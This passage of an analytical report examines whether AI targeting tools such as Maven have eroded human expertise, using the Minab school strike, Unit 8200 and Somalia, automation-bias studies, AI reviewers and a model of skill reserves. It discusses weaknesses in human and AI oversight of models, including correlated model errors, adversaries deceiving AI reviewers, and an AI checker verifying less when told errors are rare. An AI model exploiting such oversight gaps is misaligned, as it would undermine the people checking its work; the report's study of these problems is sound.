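It is also uncertain whether a full team would have saved the school. Ten people dividing the roughly 1,000 targets struck on the first day would have had about 100 each to review, though they could have started before the war. They would have had to concentrate on the riskiest sites, which might not have included a target recorded as part of a naval base.

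Everyone else had little time too. According to Bloomberg, staff used Maven to cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said of AI targeting in general that human approval may not guarantee control as the time to intervene shrinks.

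A UN fact-finding mission called the school "clearly identifiable", and most people could recognise a playground in a recent photograph. Expertise would have mattered more if the mistake had been subtle. The officers who vetted the target would probably have found the error if they had received such a photograph and had an afternoon to study it. This suggests they lacked current data, time or the will to look, rather than competence.

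Lost expertise might still have contributed. An experienced targeting officer might have been suspicious of a record that nobody had updated for years and asked for a new image without a prompt from the software. The staff who expected Maven to flag such problems may have stopped looking for them themselves. But this is only a possibility, because the reports don't describe the staff's training or experience, or how they had worked before Maven.

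In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Air Force lieutenant colonel Patricia Brennan argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. Her advice is sound, but Minab is weak evidence that analysts have lost this ability.

### Was the software at fault?

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Palantir later added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inaccuracies "that human review missed". Erfan treats this as a fix for the gap that contributed to the strike. But a company might also add such functions after someone else's mistake, so the change does not prove that Maven malfunctioned.

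EconoTimes, also citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Both statements can be true, though Petraeus was giving an opinion, not reporting the inquiry's findings. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* goes further and says the early speculation about AI was wrong.

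If the database was wrong, careful planners working by hand could have chosen the same building. AI would have made that mistake more likely by adding targets faster than people could check them. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

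The new Maven functions could catch future outdated records, but they would also take over a check that analysts might otherwise learn to make.

### The unreleased inquiry

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had not published its findings as of 26 November, according to O'Connor. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. The formal investigation was to include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike.

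The investigating officer, who came from outside Central Command, reportedly submitted a first version in April. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, said the work was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July. On 15 October Bloomberg reported that the report had been nearly finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. According to Crust News, which relays Bloomberg's account, the report lists flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and too much reliance on AI as causes.

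The UN mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and judged that leaving the database out of date "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department rejected the report as not credible.

The military also skipped a standard check after the strike. It normally assesses the damage from a notable strike in three stages. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said the first two stages were complete within a week, but nobody had ordered the third by early July. An American official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it. One source instead said the Pentagon was in "damage control". A year earlier, a third-stage DIA assessment had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear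 sites, and the agency's director later lost his job.

If the sources are right, the military had analysts who could have examined the mistake but chose not to ask them. Central Command also restricted access to the investigators' interview findings, so officers who were still planning strikes could not learn from them. Such secrecy can deprive people of feedback as much as automation can.

Publishing the report would probably show which warnings appeared and who saw them. To establish whether the people involved lacked competence, investigators would also need their training and work histories and Maven's logs, which might show how long each person spent on the target. Investigators could then give similar officers the same file, with and without Maven's recommendation, and see who found the school.

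Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a separate near miss that spring. A report prepared with AI falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the military, which began planning a response. Judging the claim about the cargo would have taken more expertise than recognising a playground, so this incident may be a better place to look for lost analytic skill. That would require knowing who reviewed the report before it circulated and what made someone doubt it.

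### Unit 8200 before the Hamas attack

Unit 8200 intercepts and analyses communications for Israeli military intelligence. Its best-known failure was a missed warning before 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters crossed from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people in Israel.

The claim that technology had displaced expertise comes largely from Elizabeth Dwoskin's *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war* (2024), a Washington Post investigation. Under Yossi Sariel, who had written a book about combining human and machine intelligence, the unit heavily emphasized engineering and AI. Former commanders told the Post that this had made it harder for analysts to raise warnings with senior officers, and was a major reason the attack surprised Israel. The Post also reported that software had trouble with Arabic slang. Hamas members used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the system could not distinguish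 the two meanings, though a person who knew the dialect and the speakers would have had a better chance.

Unit 8200 still had people who understood Hamas. Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in The New York Times in November 2023 that Israel had obtained Hamas's plan for the October 7 attack more than a year in advance. In July 2023 an experienced Unit 8200 analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. The analyst had the competence and the data, but the warning failed because a colonel in the division responsible for Gaza dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

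The unit as a whole may have lost expertise even though it had one good analyst. Several people with the same knowledge might have been harder to dismiss, and a colonel who knew Hamas better might have listened. The Times also reported that the unit had stopped listening to Hamas fighters' handheld radios about a year before the attack, because it considered this wasted effort. That decision left analysts with less data, but it could also reflect poor judgement about which data mattered.

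In its reply to the Post, the army defended its AI tools, saying they make targeting more accurate and reduce harm to civilians, but it did not address whether the unit had lost language and regional specialists. In its own inquiry, published in February 2025, the army blamed a long-held belief that Hamas was not seeking a major war, and people with excellent Arabic can hold that belief too.

The army has since acted as if it lacked such knowledge. In July 2025 Israeli media reported that the army planned to teach Islamic studies to all military intelligence personnel and Arabic to half of them. It also planned to reopen a department that had promoted Arabic in schools, six years after closing it to save money. Having fewer students of Arabic to draw on could have weakened the unit even if it had never adopted AI.

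After the attack, the dispute turned to how people checked targets in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that the Lavender system had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Its sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts examined each target independently. If +972's sources are right, the officers had too little time and obligation to check, and a fluent Arabic speaker could not have done much better in 20 seconds.

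The public record therefore shows that Unit 8200 had at least some of the necessary expertise and that the army ignored it. Former insiders allege that AI had reduced that expertise, but this is unconfirmed, and some of them may have opposed Sariel's reforms. The unit's staffing by specialism and its Arabic test scores over the previous decade would show whether and when that expertise began to decline. Its records of warnings would show whether analysts had stopped noticing threats or were still reporting them to commanders who no longer listened.

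### Somalia after Maven arrived

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, long before the war in Iran. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis published by Airwars with The Intercept on 18 November, compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
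| Civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher average toll per strike, but with numbers this small, a few especially deadly strikes could account for them.

The analysis finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians. That is a fair challenge to the claim that AI makes targeting more precise, but it doesn't establish that Maven increased the harm. The US government also loosened its rules for strikes in March 2017, when President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities and gave commanders more freedom to attack. Maven arrived nine months later, so the period before it includes both stricter and looser rules.

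Information on which strikes used Maven is still classified. Some of the 153 may not have used it, and in others AI may have found the right target but commanders misjudged the danger to people nearby.

The analysts watching the drone video and the commanders approving strikes were supposed to catch mistakes. Nothing in the figures suggests they were less competent than their predecessors. The timing also makes lost expertise an unlikely explanation, at least at first, because analysts working in early 2018 had learned their jobs without Maven. Some might have been out of practice by late 2019, but only if they had stopped searching the video themselves.

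During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men, and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

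The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was to infer that the people inside were a threat. An expert with more time might have questioned that inference, but the commander was in the middle of a raid, and most surveillance aircraft were watching the compound.

To find out what Maven changed in Somalia, researchers would need to know which strikes it supported and compare them with unaided strikes under the same rules. To link any difference to expertise, they would also need the analysts' training records, the time the analysts had for each target, and the original video, which other analysts could review without knowing what the software had marked.

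## Do human experts still catch errors that AI makes?

Experts usually catch more of a machine's errors than beginners do, but they still miss many, especially when the machine misses something and gives no alert. People working with AI also tend to do worse than the better of the two would alone, and AI reviewers now match or beat human ones at some kinds of checking. The case for human checkers is therefore getting weaker on narrow tasks with a clear right answer, but it remains strong for plans, for facts missing from the AI's data, and for decisions about whether a strike's benefits outweigh its harms. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and science, and the closest military experiment tested students.

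If experts were no better than beginners at spotting a machine's mistakes, a military force could lose its experts without weakening its oversight of the machine. The most direct way to test whether experts are better is to give wrong advice to people with different levels of skill and compare how often they notice the errors.

### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* describes a test of 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. The cadets used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

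They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. The 702 came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These percentages are out of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

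It is less clear why the cadets did better. During practice, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. But once the study controlled for group, people with higher practice scores were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. The cadets also changed their answers about half as often as the public, so some of their resistance may have been stubbornness. They did respond to the adviser's quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often for one with extensive testing as for one still in training.

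The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which it calls algorithm aversion. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The paper says it counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the 516 trials it counted for cadets are almost exactly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 percent ≈ 519). The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer and the cadet kept it.

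These cadets had never identified aircraft professionally, so the experiment is better evidence about military education than about expertise. It also couldn't measure what people do when a machine fails to raise an alert.

The nine-country survey also examined familiarity with AI. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with some background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more likely to defer to it than none. But these figures combine good and bad advice, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean better judgement. Few people were at the top of the scale, since only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The pattern may also have changed since 2022, when few people had used a chatbot.

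### Radiologists with wrong advice

Medical studies can compare people who have done the same job for different lengths of time. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed a new AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

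| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the software's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got over half of those cases wrong. When the suggestion was correct, the three experience groups performed almost equally. A hospital that looked only at cases the software got right would have had little idea which readers it most needed to keep.

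In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) cautions that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient depended on these readings. The study shows that experts are susceptible, but it doesn't give an error rate for ordinary work.

Newer experiments suggest that experience helps more when AI raises a false alarm than when it misses something. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked scans for aneurysms, weak spots in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. When the AI marked harmless features as aneurysms, inexperienced readers rated only 23 percent of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63 percent when they worked alone. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent unremarkable both times. Each group contributed only 30 readings per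 condition, so experience may protect readers less than it appears to.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, read the same cases with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the median share they found fell from 71 percent alone to 39 percent with the AI. On the 14 cases where the AI raised a false alarm, they did better with it, correctly clearing 39 percent instead of 21 percent.

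The readers had found most of those cancers six weeks earlier, so they had the skill but did not use it. Eye tracking showed that they fixed their gaze slightly less often on the cancers the AI had missed, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This small change may not explain the whole fall. Readers may also have looked at a suspicious spot and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* calls this a pilot study, and the researchers had deliberately filled nearly half the test with AI errors.

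An analyst who relies on Maven to highlight vehicles is exposed to the same failure, as were the staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence about the school site in Minab. Hiring more experienced people would help less with this kind of error than with a wrong label, unless they also did their own searches.

Teaching people about AI does not reliably prevent the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions had no planted errors. Sánchez notes that every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so it may still have helped. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came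 from a human expert. If so, replacing an AI adviser with a confident military officer would not remove the danger.

### The case against human checkers

Even if experts outperform beginners, a military force may not need either. An expert who reviews the output of software more accurate than they are may introduce more errors than they remove. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes the philosophical version of this point, the track-record argument. According to this argument, if an adviser is reliably better than you, you will be right most often by adopting its answer outright, because mixing in your own opinion lowers your average accuracy.

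Kahn (2025) explains in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from a carrier. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and a pilot who corrects it makes a crash more likely.

The broadest evidence comes from two meta-analyses by Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues. In 2024 they combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), adding AI to people who were better than it raised their performance by 0.46 standard deviations, while adding people to an AI that was better than them lowered its performance by 0.54. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example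 in which people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent.

Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first. People with AI again did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second result rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments measured how well the AI did by itself.

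As software becomes more accurate, an expert needs more skill to improve on it, and even a competent one can add more errors than they remove. Suppose software labels 1,000 buildings and gets 900 right. An expert catches half of the 100 errors but wrongly overrules 3 percent of the correct labels, or 27. The total falls from 100 errors to 77. Now suppose a better version gets 980 right. The same expert catches 10 of the 20 errors but wrongly overrules about 29 correct labels, so the total rises from 20 to 39. To break even, the expert could wrongly overrule only about 1 percent of the correct labels.

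People may also check AI's work less carefully as the AI improves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI assessed applications less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

But the calculation gives every error equal weight, and a targeting staff should not. If the expert can only hold a strike for a second look, the 29 wrong objections cause delays, but the 10 right ones may save a school. That makes the expert worth keeping even though total errors have risen. If the targets are incoming missiles, wrong objections could also be fatal. The meta-analyses can't settle this because they pool measures as different as speed, accuracy and creative quality.

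How people and AI divide the work also seems to matter. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI handled separate parts of a task. This is a correlation across very different studies, but it fits the mammography result. A reader who searches the areas the software handles badly adds more than one who rechecks what it marked.

### AI reviewers in place of people

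A military could agree that AI's work needs checking and still give that job to another AI. The best comparison of AI and human reviewers so far comes from scientific peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*. On a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60 percent and the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48 percent. No human reviewer had raised about a quarter of the points that the AI reviewers made.

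In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper, and the 11 systems together caught 93. A human checker with a minute or so for each decision would struggle to compete on similar work.

Several AI reviewers together catch fewer errors than their number suggests. Litvak's systems all missed the same seven of 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently of one another, they would almost certainly have caught all 100. All seven were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took, and no system flagged its absence. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have, but no human experts took the test. The study also didn't count false alarms, which take someone time to dismiss.

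Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21 percent of their points and pairs of human reviewers in 3 percent. The overlap between models may be a worse problem in forecasting, which is closer to intelligence work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three leading models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean they always erred together. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Those models are no longer the best, but newer ones may not be more varied. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were most similar among accurate models and those from the same developer.

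People also share mistakes, as Israeli intelligence did when it believed that Hamas did not want a major war. Four analysts who trained in the same office and read the same summaries may be little better than one at catching errors. A force should therefore compare actual groups of checkers rather than assume that a human panel is diverse.

AI reviewers can also become less careful. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check AI-written summaries of company accounts and counted how often it looked up the original figures. It checked more when the experimenter told it that errors were common, and less when it expected them to be rare. A headquarters that overstated its software's reliability could therefore make both human and AI reviewers check less carefully.

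Enemies deliberately try to deceive military systems, which is rarely a problem with scientific papers. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that AI review systems often failed when someone deliberately manipulated them. People are easy to deceive too, but not all in the same way. An enemy who finds a decoy that fools one copy of a model can use it against every copy, including the one checking the first copy's work.

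These findings justify using AI reviewers alongside people, and probably in place of people who only have time to glance at a target. They don't yet show that a force could manage with AI reviewers alone. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reaches a similar view after finding that reviews by different models together caught only 56.7 percent of the errors planted in AI-generated work.

### Facts outside the data

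Lange rejects the track-record argument as a general rule and lists four reasons not to defer to an AI. The question may lie outside the field in which the AI has proved itself, the AI may have a record of systematic error, an equally reliable source may disagree, or a person may have evidence that the AI probably did not consider. Recognising any of these requires some knowledge of the subject or the AI, so a beginner could miss all four.

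The last reason may explain much of what human checkers have achieved so far. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people without specialist knowledge to judge answers from GPT-4. The participants knew that the model was usually right but sometimes wrong, yet after researching online they became more confident even in its false answers. The researchers also re-examined an earlier experiment with more hopeful results and concluded that its participants had probably done well partly because they already knew answers that the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

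In war, some relevant facts will always be slow to reach a model, such as what an informant said this morning or why a village has moved its market. But much of people's advantage over models comes from systems that don't share data. At Minab, software with access to both databases could have shown the analyst's 2019 correction alongside the target record in seconds. If a force improves its data, it will need fewer people who remember what its databases omit.

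It is harder to think of a consideration that nobody has written down. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a US Army War College exercise in July 2025 in which Army strategists used AI to help plan a response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the strategists nor the AI mentioned Taiwan, and the person running the exercise noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that generative AI is inherently unable to make this kind of connection. One exercise can't establish that, especially since the system ran on GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026, and the strategists missed Taiwan too. But the exercise does show an experienced person catching an omission made by both the AI and a group of less experienced officers.

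### Is checking easier than doing?

Many people expect human oversight to survive because checking an answer is easier than finding one. Mathematics is the best example, since a program called a proof checker can confirm every step of a proof written in a formal language, no matter how long the proof is or how hard it was to discover. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to follow the proof itself.

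In medicine, AI has helped doctors more with some tasks than with others. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, breast screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the work of reading X-rays by 44 percent. In another trial, 50 doctors worked through complicated written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

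Sánchez suggests that the doctors could not tell when to accept the better answer because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a radiologist can check a marked spot quickly by looking at it. Neither trial tested this explanation, and the doctors may just have used GPT-4 badly. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that people defer to a machine more as its output gets harder to verify.

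Most staff work requires overall judgement, as a diagnosis does, more than checking a single marked spot. In another War College game in July 2025, officers asked an AI system for a plan, and it produced one that looked sound but ignored their resource limits. They took half an hour to notice, and even then one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. The officers did find the flaw, but it was a shortage, which simple arithmetic can confirm.

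Checking work is much easier than doing it when the error is on the page, but hardly easier when something has been left out. To find what a plan leaves out, a checker has to think of what a good plan would have contained, which is most of the work of planning. The same goes for finding a threat missing from an intelligence assessment or a cancer that the software has not marked.

### Which expertise keeps its value

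Skill at routine recognition will probably lose value first. If software identifies vehicles more accurately than people and a second system can check the labels, few analysts need to be good at labelling vehicles. The ability to search an image without prompts from the software will stay useful for longer, because it lets analysts catch what the software misses. Its value will fall as those misses become rare, unless an enemy has learned to cause them.

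Knowing how an AI system fails is becoming more useful, but it supplements knowledge of the subject and cannot replace it. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, lists nine skills for young radiologists, including asking what data trained the software, noticing when it starts to fail on local patients, and disagreeing with it in public. Pesapane points out that none of the nine is about finding the cancer. But the first is to form an opinion before looking at the AI's, and a radiologist who cannot find cancers cannot form a useful one.

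The broad knowledge that lets someone notice what is missing, such as a regional specialist's sense of what a government would normally do next, should stay useful for longer. It applies to the plans and assessments that are hardest to verify, and the AI reviewers in Litvak's test were weakest at catching omissions. This prediction depends partly on how AI develops, and nobody has shown that experienced planners or analysts reliably catch the omissions that current models make.

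More accurate AI would not settle who should decide whether a strike or a war is worth the harm it causes. A model may predict civilian deaths better than any officer, but someone still has to decide how many would be acceptable to destroy a bridge, and answer for that decision. Kahn hopes that AI will free people to spend more time on such choices, including whether an attack complies with the law of war. Wilcox and Metcalf go further and argue that violence must stay tied to human moral judgement.

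This would be a reason to keep people in command even if they forecast worse than the machine, but it does not make them good at the task. They also cannot do it alone, because someone has to be able to check the facts they rely on. An officer who weighs civilian deaths against the value of a command post is weighing the wrong things if the building is a clinic.

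## How much checking ability should a force keep in reserve?

Officers who need people to check the facts behind a decision also need them when the software isn't working. How much of this ability a force should keep depends on which errors it must catch, how many it can tolerate missing, and how long it would take to restore the software or train more people. An economic model published in September 2026 calculates the required level from these factors and shows why a force that buys better software may let its people's skills fall below that level. However, the model's numbers are invented, and no force seems to have published the measurements needed to calculate its own level.

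### People and software as sources of evidence

The model comes from Gan and Gan, one an economist at Texas A&M University and the other a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their example is a team that maintains important software and uses an automated checker to find mistakes in each change. The model also fits a targeting cell whose software warns analysts when a nominated building may not be a military target.

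Analysts in such a cell can draw on three kinds of evidence. Some is obvious to anyone, such as a red cross painted on a roof. Some comes from the software. The rest comes from the analysts' own training and experience, which lets them notice, for example, that a supposed command post has no antenna. The three kinds add together, so a cell with skilled analysts and weak software can catch as many errors as one with weaker analysts and better software.

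But the analysts' skill fades unless they practise, and they get through fewer images by hand than the software would. Training also takes time to have any effect. The organisation weighs these drawbacks against the harm from missed errors. Gan and Gan assume that it foresees the loss of skill, so if it lets skills run down in their model, it has decided that they aren't worth maintaining.

They measure detection with the sensitivity index, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", which psychologists use to describe how well someone can tell two things apart. It combines the hit rate, which is the share of real errors people catch, with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound work they wrongly object to:

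*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is about −1.645. Analysts who catch half of the bad targets while objecting to 5 percent of the good ones have a *d′* of about 1.645. Analysts who object to half of the bad targets and half of the good ones have a *d′* of zero, because they can't tell the two apart.

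In the model, the squares of *d′* add up:

*d′*² = *B* + *K* + *C*

*B* is the evidence that anyone could use, *K* is the analysts' skill, and *C* is the software's contribution, which drops to zero when the software fails. Skill changes from one period to the next:

next period's *K* = *qK* + *u*

The share of skill that survives is *q*, and *u* is whatever new practice and training add.

### Why better software can leave weaker people

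Suppose a cell objects to 5 percent of good targets and *B* is 0.25, as in Gan and Gan's illustration. With no software and no training, the cell would catch about 13 percent of the errors. Training that adds one unit of skill would raise this to 30 percent. With weak software (*C* = 2.25), the same training raises detection from 47 to 59 percent. With very good software (*C* = 16), it raises detection only from 99.1 to 99.4 percent, so the training costs just as much but adds almost nothing until the software fails.

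An organisation with better software therefore has less reason to train its people. Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the quality of their software. Each loses its software completely after it has worked for a long time. The figures in the table come from these simulations, not from tests of real people.

| Software | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
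|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best software gives up routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the software fails, its staff do little better than people with no training. They recover because the organisation starts rebuilding their skills at once, and after ten periods they are only six percentage points behind the staff who had the weakest software. Gan and Gan do not specify how long a period is. If it is a week, a force might get through the worst of the skill shortage by postponing some strikes, but if it is a year, a war could end before the staff recover.

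The size of the drop depends on numbers that Gan and Gan chose for the illustration. Staff lose 15 percent of their skill each period, the software is down for a fifth of the time in the long run, and an outage lasts a little over eight periods on average. The direction of the effect doesn't depend on these values. In a simpler two-period version, they prove that if software and skill can replace each other, better software never leads an organisation to choose more practice and training, and leads it to choose less if it was doing any. The studies of airline pilots and colonoscopy fit this prediction but do not test it.

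The Pentagon gives its staff reasons to practise less. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reports that one official said staff could not bring a product into the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once. The official wanted people to learn how to use the tools. Staff would still get practice if they wrote their own draft before consulting the AI, but the rule doesn't require this.

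### Average losses and guaranteed minimums

Over a long simulated history that includes outages, the organisation with the best software misses 8.8 percent of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0 percent. During the outages, the organisation with the best software misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the one with the weakest. If only total harm matters, a force should buy the best software and accept that its people will do badly when it fails.

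A force might instead want a guarantee, for example that its analysts will catch at least half of the misidentified targets even on their first day without software. Rare outages have little effect on an average, but a guarantee has to hold whenever one occurs. A guarantee also doesn't require estimates of how often outages will happen or how long they will last. Organisations can seldom make these estimates from their own history, and a force would learn little from years of peacetime use about how often an enemy could jam its networks.

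Gan and Gan calculate the cost of guaranteeing 50 percent when all three organisations start with the same skill. The guarantee adds no cost with the two weaker kinds of software, because those organisations would keep enough skill anyway. It raises costs by about 15 percent with the best software, which still has the lowest total cost. In the model's arbitrary units, that total is about 0.81 per period with the guarantee, compared with 1.20 for the middle software and 1.84 for the weakest. The illustration therefore supports buying good software and spending part of the savings on practice.

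These results assume that the organisation bears all the harm from its mistakes. If an organisation with the middle software bears only 30 percent of that harm, it keeps less than a quarter as much skill, and its staff catch 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent when the software fails. This second case is probably closer to a targeting cell, because many of the people harmed by its mistakes live in another country. A cell that chose its own level of skill would then keep too little, which is a reason for someone outside the cell to set the minimum.

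### Covering the time before help arrives

People's skill has to stay above the minimum until help arrives. Suppose the analysts need a skill level of 1, lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and cannot benefit from new training until four periods after the software fails. If they start at exactly 1, they meet the requirement at first but then fall to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. To have a skill level of 1 in the last period before the training takes effect, they must start with:

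1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37

More generally, the starting level must be at least *K\** ÷ *q*^(*L*−1), where *K\** is the skill required and *L* is the number of periods before new training helps. The exponent is *L* − 1 because the analysts make their first decisions before they have lost any skill.

Gan and Gan count the departure of trained staff as lost skill. If analysts lose 5 percent of their skill each month and training takes six months to take effect, the cell would need to start about 29 percent above its minimum. If 3 percent of the trained analysts also leave each month and complete beginners replace them, that margin rises to about 50 percent. These rates are only examples, but they show why a force that moves people on quickly, as the US Army did with its Patriot crews, needs a larger reserve to give the same guarantee.

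A cell needs a smaller reserve if analysts already in training will arrive during the outage. Its existing analysts may also stop losing skill once they have to search images by hand all day, which would reduce the reserve further. If the cell has another independent way to check targets, or can safely postpone its strikes, it may need little or no human reserve.

Jamming and the loss of a supplier make different demands on a targeting cell. If an enemy jams the link to the software for two days, the cell has no time to train anyone and must rely on the skills its analysts already have. Jamming may also stop new photographs from arriving. In the model, this lowers *B* as well as *C*, so analysts need more skill to catch the same share of errors.

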